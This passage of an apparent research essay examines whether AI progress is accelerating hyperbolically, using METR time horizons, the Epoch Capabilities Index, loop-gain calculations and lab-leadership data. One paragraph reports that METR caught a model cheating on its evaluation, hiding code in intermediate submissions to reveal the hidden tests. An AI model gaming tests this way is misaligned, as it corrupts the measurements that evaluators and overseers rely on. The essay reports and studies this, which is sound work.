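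Early checks of the forecast were not very informative. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that a published *AI 2027* graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. But titotal had already established that the graph did not come from the model. After nine months, the 10% curve by itself gives 65 minutes and an exponential with the same first doubling gives 60, a difference too small for any measurement of AI to detect.

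### One hyperbola out of five

Other series have produced even less evidence of hyperbolic growth. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026), Pedersen half-jokingly fitted hyperbolas to five measures: scores on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam for AI), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the yearly number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour.

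Fitting all five series with a shared asymptote failed because a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. The best-fitting date was therefore always the last one the search allowed. Pedersen then fitted each series separately and counted only those for which some finite date fitted better than all later ones. Only the papers series qualified, with a date in 2034. A reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the date because MMLU had not contributed to it.

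Pedersen's measures of AI capability could hardly have revealed a hyperbola if there was one, so they don't show that machines were improving steadily, as Pedersen concluded. An exam score cannot rise above 100%, and neither can the share of code that AI writes, for which Pedersen had only two data points. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Pedersen's other conclusion was that people's excitement accelerated, and the count of papers does show that a research topic became fashionable.

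### A single speed-up in the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better check, because it combines many benchmarks into one score and Epoch AI can add harder ones as models improve. Its scale is logarithmic, like Elo, so a straight line on the index means that the odds of success on a given benchmark question grow exponentially.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Later Epoch data, up to September 2026, show a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index.

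On a logarithmic scale, a hyperbola's slope doubles whenever the time left before its asymptote halves. If the asymptote were at the end of 2027, the slope would have nearly tripled between April 2024 and September 2026, and the readings are much too steady for that. If it were at the end of 2040, the slope would have risen by only 17%, about the same as the difference between Epoch's 14 points and OpenAI's 16.4. The ECI is therefore strong evidence against an asymptote in the next year or so, but almost no evidence either way about one in the 2040s.

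METR found a much larger acceleration inside Anthropic, working with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Part of the difference from Epoch's reading comes from models the public has not seen. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but the internal models don't fit this account.

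METR gave reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot judge the estimate for themselves.

Even if the 1.9 is right, it doesn't determine whether the trend is hyperbolic. If a hyperbola produced both average speeds and the index is logarithmic, the asymptote would fall in about autumn 2027, whatever the value of q. Across the confidence interval, it could fall anywhere from early 2027 to late 2028. But a single doubling of the pace in October 2025, which has no asymptote, fits the same two speeds exactly. Telling the two apart would require data from at least a third period.

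### When a measure goes to infinity by itself

A hyperbola in the time horizon might also result from how METR defines the time horizon. Suppose an AI agent fails at random, on average 0.1 times per hour of task length, and its developers reduce that rate by 0.02 failures per hour every year.

| Year | Failures per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6.9 hours |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8.7 hours |
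| 2 | 0.06 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 | 17 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola with q = 1, although the developers cut the failure rate by the same modest amount every year and there was no feedback loop. If they had halved the failure rate every year instead, the horizon would have grown exponentially. The asymptote means only that the agent no longer fails at this kind of task. Valentin2026 makes a similar point, that AI could do every task in METR's collection without being able to produce a research breakthrough.

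METR's tasks are narrower than most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

An AI's measured time horizon depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with how reliable people are at each task length, so that an AI counts as human-level if it matches people at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applied this measure and got a horizon of more than 800,000 years for Claude. One reader replied that either the parameters or the whole model must be wrong. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that have to answer without first reasoning in writing. Under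 that condition, GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's records of its own research tasks with the forecasts from *AI 2027* and an extension of METR's trend. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either forecast implied.

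### The latest time horizons

Longer tasks are harder to use for measurement. A statistician who works with METR said in the discussion of the reanalysis that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. For the rest, METR used estimates. He had heard that for some tasks with both an estimated and a real completion time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the real time. A factor of three is about one and a half doublings, or roughly six months of progress at the recent pace.

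Models have also begun to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR may learn a lot about one model from five tasks, but that is too few to show how a long trend is bending.

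In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

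The most recent evidence on the time horizon trend favours exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check. It doesn't rule out mildly hyperbolic growth, and a trend in coding may not carry over to tasks that need judgement.

### What would tell the curves apart

The most useful data would be several more doublings on one set of tasks, with reliable human times for the longest tasks. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, two or three are enough to distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. If each takes 10% less time than the last, as in *AI 2027*, the hyperbola is only about one doubling ahead of the exponential after five doublings. If the first takes about four months, all five would take almost a year and a half, and each measurement would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two to show the difference.

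The dates would also have to be right. METR dates each model by its public release, but a laboratory may have finished it months earlier. As titotal points out, if companies shorten that delay, models appear closer together and progress looks faster than it was. Dating models by when training ended would remove this effect. Measuring generation times would also help, because by Ord's theorem they have to shrink towards zero for a real asymptote. Forecasters should choose the measure, the curve and the fitting method before the new results arrive, since small changes in method reversed the result of the LessWrong fit.

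Even with perfect data, none of these fits could identify what drives the growth, because they use only dates and scores. The same curve could come from one laboratory's AI improving its successors, from discoveries spreading between rivals, or from investors spending more each year. The ECI's faster rise since April 2024 is compatible with all three. To separate them, researchers would have to see how progress responds when one input changes and the others do not, for instance when a laboratory's supply of chips stops growing while its AI systems keep improving.

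## How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research today?

To find out how much AI is speeding up its own development, researchers can estimate the strength of the feedback loop directly. Leaving aside revenue from customers, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop gain by multiplying three quantities:

- the return to research (doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort)
- how much more research effort a laboratory gets from a more capable model
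- how much more capable models become when algorithms get more efficient.

Progress would accelerate by itself if the product were above 1, but the value estimated from public figures is about 0.56. In a METR research note, two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models trained with 1% more compute scored about 0.065 points higher. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so tripling algorithmic efficiency would add about 7 points.

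They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if 1% better algorithms lead to at least 1% more research effort. Making algorithms 1% better adds 0.065 points to a model's score, so each additional point must lead to about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

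A longer comparison suggests that the real figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The loop gain is therefore

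1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

To reach 1, staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

A gain of 0.56 is still strong feedback. One doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.56 doublings, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. If researchers and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the loop would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as without it, but the pace would then level off.

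The result depends heavily on the return to research. With the other figures unchanged, a return above about 1.8, instead of 1, would raise the loop gain above 1.

### How much progress does research effort buy?

Published estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1.8. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's research equation to five kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they had 255 efficiency measurements and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field.

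| Software | Period | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

The two fields closest to modern AI are computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates would put the loop gain at 0.8 and 0.9, close to the threshold, but the ranges are too wide to tell whether AI is above or below it.

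The chess result shows that the calibration's method can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues found with the full model. This shortcut works only if growth has settled onto a steady path, and Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when developers added a small neural network.

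Cunningham and colleagues use the same shortcut for AI. If it overestimates the return as much as it did for chess, the true return is about a third and the loop gain about 0.2. In the other four fields, the shortcut's estimate was at most 40% too high, but each field had only one measurement, which could hardly have revealed a larger error.

It is hard to show that research effort drives progress at all. In the US economy, productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the extra researchers made no difference. They did find that testing affected Stockfish's progress.

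The rate of algorithmic improvement is also uncertain. The threefold figure covers pretraining up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for AI development as a whole, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, a tenfold improvement implies a return of 2.1 and a loop gain of 1.2, which would reverse the earlier conclusion. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had grown tenfold a year, the return would again be 1.

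Eth and Davidson estimate a return between 1 and 4. They rely largely on the figures from Erdil and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent. They also compare how fast algorithms in general became more efficient, typically 28% a year, with how fast the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew, about 7% a year. This gives a ratio of 4, though they warn readers to treat it with great caution. They then raise their estimate because better training, better scaffolding and faster ways of running a model multiply one another's effects, and because measures of efficiency miss new abilities. Each adjustment could double the return, but both rest largely on judgement.

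All of these fields had growing amounts of computing, so an estimate that counts only researchers attributes to the researchers progress that the extra chips made possible. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to 0.5–2 for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Combined with the other two figures in the calibration, this range gives a loop gain between 0.3 and 1.1.

### How much more research does a better model produce?

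The METR note calls this feedback the most uncertain link in the loop. Laboratories and evaluators have published many relevant figures, but none measures how much total research effort rises with each point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures below. The training-speed results come from *Automating AI Research*, a 2026 essay by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

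| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain, METR survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain, April 2026 | About 4 times | Self-reported and probably too high |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about eightfold | More code is not necessarily more research |
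| How often Claude made better research decisions than people at Anthropic | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Covers decisions, not whole projects |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | 2.9 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | One task that a computer can score |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures use, not results |

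There is good reason to distrust self-reports. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about productivity today, but it shows why direct measurement is worthwhile.

If the gain over those 16 points was less than fourfold, the loop would need a much higher return to research to sustain itself.

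| Return to research | Loop gain if AI help is worth 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would overstate the effect, because it applies only to people's work and research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people's work has a third of the weight in research, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop gain would be 0.19.

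Spending offers another way to estimate this link. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, 1% more AI labour raises its research effort by a percentage equal to AI labour's share of the budget. When that share is a tenth, research effort rises by 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one more point on the index has roughly the same effect as running 15–30% more AI labour. With a share of a tenth, a point would therefore add only 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop gain would be 0.1–0.2. Reaching the 15% threshold would require spending at least half of the research budget, and possibly all of it, on running AI researchers.

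No laboratory publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, in which case the 9% figure from the staff survey is too high. But they derived the value of a point by combining two studies of different tasks and older models. OpenAI's 100-fold increase also suggests the share is rising quickly.

The value of AI labour may fall as laboratories use more of it. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already worked on improving. METR estimates that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress had mostly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to someone who can pick only the low apples on a tree. The experiment covered one task, and the agent's results came from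 a single run.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the loop gain over those points would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calibration is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the next model.

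### A few big ideas or many small ones?

Clark argues that AI can do much of AI research without being very original, because the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. AI systems have become much better at this kind of work. On CORE-Bench, where they must reproduce published results using the researchers' code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

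AI agents do less well when they have to run more of the research process. PostTrainBench tests how well an agent can improve a small language model through further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions that human researchers trained. Clark concedes that AI cannot yet produce radically new ideas, and says progress would be slower without such ideas.

How much slower depends on where past progress came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to match its original performance. Most of the individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7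 times. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold yearly figure, had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the difference disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network for handling text, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance both had to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352-fold. A better rule for dividing a budget between bigger models and more data adds another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

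This counts against Clark's argument. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an AI system that is good at finding small improvements would automate the kind of work that produced only about a tenth of the gains.

The 72% figure is far from certain, however. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, though it adds that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use growing amounts of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size, so a modest change in the measured trend would greatly alter the result. Their study also covers ideas only up to 2023, before laboratories made heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason.

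Better data may account for some of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, from filtering text to creating exercises for later training. Filtering seems to give only a one-time gain. But AI systems might help design new exercises, and data could then become part of the feedback loop.

### Is a better algorithm as good as more chips?

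To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as tripling training compute. A rough check gives some support to their slope of 6.5. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so with that slope the Epoch index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. The best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, but it rose only about half as fast before then, so the slope does not explain the whole record.

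The assumption that algorithms and chips are interchangeable is doubtful if many algorithms work better at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues describe a laboratory that trains ever larger transformers of a modern type that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Compared with an LSTM, these models appear to become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient and show no progress. The laboratory has discovered nothing new during this time. The apparent gain over the LSTM comes only from buying more chips, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

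If the supply of chips stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct gains of about 2.1-fold a year for the largest models. Small models gained less than a hundredfold over 11 years, which is at most 1.5-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, these rates imply returns to research of about 0.7 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones, and loop gains of about 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

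Newer figures give more reason to think that AI can progress without ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year, measured against a fixed target that is now modest.

Improvements that depend on scale are also harder to find, because a small experiment may show little benefit from a valuable idea. Some ideas might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones. Automated researchers limited to small experiments could therefore overlook an advance as important as the transformer.

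### Can more thinking replace experiments?

When AI labour becomes plentiful, computing power for experiments may become the scarce input. For example, a laboratory where labour and experiments start out equally important might get a thousand times as much labour without any more experiments. Whether this shortage stops an explosion depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

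| Elasticity of substitution | Resulting research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | Twice as much |
| 0 | No increase |

If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can raise research effort without limit. If it is below 1, experiments limit how far research effort can rise, however many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can replace computing fairly easily, and an explosion is possible if the return to research is above 1.

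The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, which took more computing power as models grew. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, an explosion could then happen only if each improvement made further percentage gains easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

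Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, with many of the wages pieced together from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and experiments about 90%.

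The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of large experiments from the start. But the first version has a separate problem, because taking the size of the latest models into account changed the result, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of experiments. The researchers could catch mistakes before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from each result. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, and might one day let a researcher train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop.

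Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that this last gain may not help. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also make the newest models more powerful by the same factor, so the number of experiments researchers can run near the frontier stays the same. The laptop would help only if lessons from old, small models carried over to new ones, and Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think some of the most important lessons do not carry over.

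Some models of a software explosion leave out the effect of a shortage of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, models only when AI labour can replace human labour. In its calibration, such a shortage would reduce the extra research effort that each point of capability brings. Eth and Davidson instead account for the shortage by lowering the return to research, so a forecaster who uses their lower range and then subtracts for the shortage would count it twice.

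### Has the pace of research changed?

If the feedback from AI to AI research had a gain of 0.56, capability would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without that feedback. But the Epoch index for public models has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. Either the gain is smaller than 0.56, or its effect has not yet had time to build up.

METR estimates from Anthropic's internal data that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, which fits a stronger loop. If AI's help caused the entire speed-up and the pace has now settled, the loop gain would be about 0.47, with a range of 0.33 to 0.64 based on METR's confidence interval. This calculation cannot show that the gain is below 1, because it assumes the pace has settled, and a loop with a gain above 1 never settles. Anthropic may also have progressed faster for other reasons, such as having more chips.

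The capabilities of a laboratory's AI systems don't show how much they speed up its research. OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month *Research acceleration* reported that the company had succeeded by its own measurements. OpenAI meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Such a system could save a lot of labour, but experiments or the people choosing the tasks could still limit the pace of research. Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents fell behind two forecasts on the company's own research tasks is a further reason for caution.

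Claims that recursive self-improvement has begun are similarly hard to interpret. According to the METR note, some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, which would include a loop gain of 0.1. Others reserve it for fully automated research or for growth faster than exponential.

Clark sees at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters a different question, whether effective compute (which combines chips and better algorithms) would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) put it at 8%.

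Both forecasts could be right, since automating research does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. At present, on the generous fourfold figure, 1% better algorithms lead to about 0.56% more research effort. If AI did all the research and experiments were not scarce, they would lead to 1% more, because the same chips could run 1% more AI researchers. The return to research needed for an explosion would then fall from 1.8 to 1. Eth and Davidson's range for that return, with a fixed stock of chips, is 0.5 to 2, so the actual return could still be above or below what is needed.

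## Do many interacting systems move the frontier, or one leader?

Even if we knew the loop gain exactly, we would not know whether the feedback runs mostly inside one laboratory or through many laboratories that learn from each other. If one laboratory's lead helped it extend that lead, its models should stay ahead for longer and longer, and by a growing margin. If discoveries spread quickly, the lead should change hands often and the followers should stay close.

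### Who holds the lead, and for how long?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for 100 days. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with smaller jumps between successive leaders.

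OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones, so short leads for models added up to longer leads for the company. Its o1-mini led for 96 days, then its o1 led for another 98. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, an OpenAI model led from June 2025 to June 2026 except between 18 November and 11 December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. Counting companies instead of models therefore makes the record look much more like that of a single leader.

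But OpenAI's lead was short when measured by how long rivals took to match it. The same table of scores gives these delays:

| OpenAI model | Release | Score | First rival to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |
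| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 47 days |

The delays do not appear to be growing, though four cases are too few to rule out a slow trend. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of lead, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. For example, its uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely. Other indexes can rank the companies differently. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second.

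Under hyperbolic growth, Hanson's position in the old debate holds only if discoveries leak within roughly one of the leader's doubling times. Recent estimates put the time horizon's doubling time at three to four months, and most of the delays in the table are shorter than that. This is moderately strong evidence that no laboratory had pulled away from the others by mid-2026.

This is weaker evidence about why rivals kept up. They may have copied OpenAI, made the same discoveries independently, or bought the same new chips. Several laboratories could also have had their own feedback loops running at similar speeds. The index covers models that companies have released or let others test, so it would miss a large lead held by a model that a company kept private.

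### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). On the ECI it scored below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to reach its level was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also describes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning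 about photographs of furniture assembly.

A lag of four to seven months partly supports the whole-system view, since it suggests that knowledge of how to build a model of a given quality spreads quickly. But it also supports the view that a small group of leaders moves the frontier. Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models found that every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Most of the world's AI developers have therefore been following the frontier. They may have helped to move it by publishing methods that the leaders then used, but we can't tell from scores and release dates.

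### Is it cheaper to catch up than to lead?

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible and often knows part of how it was reached. A follower can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

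Epoch's table allows a rough estimate of catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 calculations to train its model and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5. If better methods account for the whole difference, catch-up progress was about 15-fold a year, compared with the usual estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress in pretraining.

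That 15-fold rate is unreliable. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and other pairs of models give very different rates. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with an eighth of the estimated training compute. By the same method, this pair implies progress of about 4,000-fold a year. DeepSeek was probably already training with far less compute than its American rivals, so the ratio reflects a difference between companies as well as a change over time.

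Followers can catch up with relatively few resources, which makes it hard for a leader to keep an advantage and supports Hanson's view of how competition works. But it doesn't show that followers help produce the discoveries. If they depend on distillation, they need a leader to learn from, and the frontier might slow down if the leader stopped. A follower that reaches last year's level with a seventh of the computing may still be unable to reach next year's. Both views can therefore be partly right, with a few laboratories making the advances and many others catching up too quickly for anyone to profit from them for long.

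### Could secret research open a wider gap?

People did most of the research behind these figures. They publish papers, talk to one another and change employers. A company whose AI systems did the research could keep the discoveries in its own data centres and would not have to sell the systems.

In a small example of this, Anthropic has already deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, so outsiders who pay for the model get less research help than it could have given them. METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic sped up more than public models suggest is consistent with such a gap, although outsiders cannot check the data.

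How much the leader's gap would widen depends on whether rivals can still copy its advances. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on the ECI and rivals match each advance four months later, so they are always 5 points behind. If automated research doubled the leader's pace and rivals still copied everything after four months, the gap would grow to 10 points and stop there. If rivals could no longer copy and continued at 15 points a year while the leader gained 30, the gap would grow by 15 points every year.

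Secrecy can also hurt the leader. In Burtsev's model of two laboratories, described near the beginning, each unit of improvement at one laboratory produced 0.8 units there and 0.3 units at its rival in the next development cycle. Suppose the leader stops sharing but still learns from everything the rival publishes. The table gives the size of each new round of improvements.

| Cycle | Either laboratory, if both share | Secretive leader | Its rival |
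|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The leader pulls further ahead of its rival, but its own improvements eventually shrink because it has less and less to learn from the rival. A laboratory can cut others off without this slowdown only if its own loop can sustain itself. If the leader's own figure were 1.1 instead of 0.8, its improvements would keep growing whatever the rival did. Nobody has measured these spillovers between real laboratories, so we can use the numbers only to see what someone arguing for a secretive leader has to assume.

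The public record is at most weak evidence that gaps are widening. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the open-weight lag at three months and about 7 points, and the later figures are four months and 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as slight. One point is much smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's score, and unequal access to chips could widen the gap just as secret research could.

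### Can agents run a research project alone?

A company can keep research inside its data centres only if its AI systems can do that research. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may fail.

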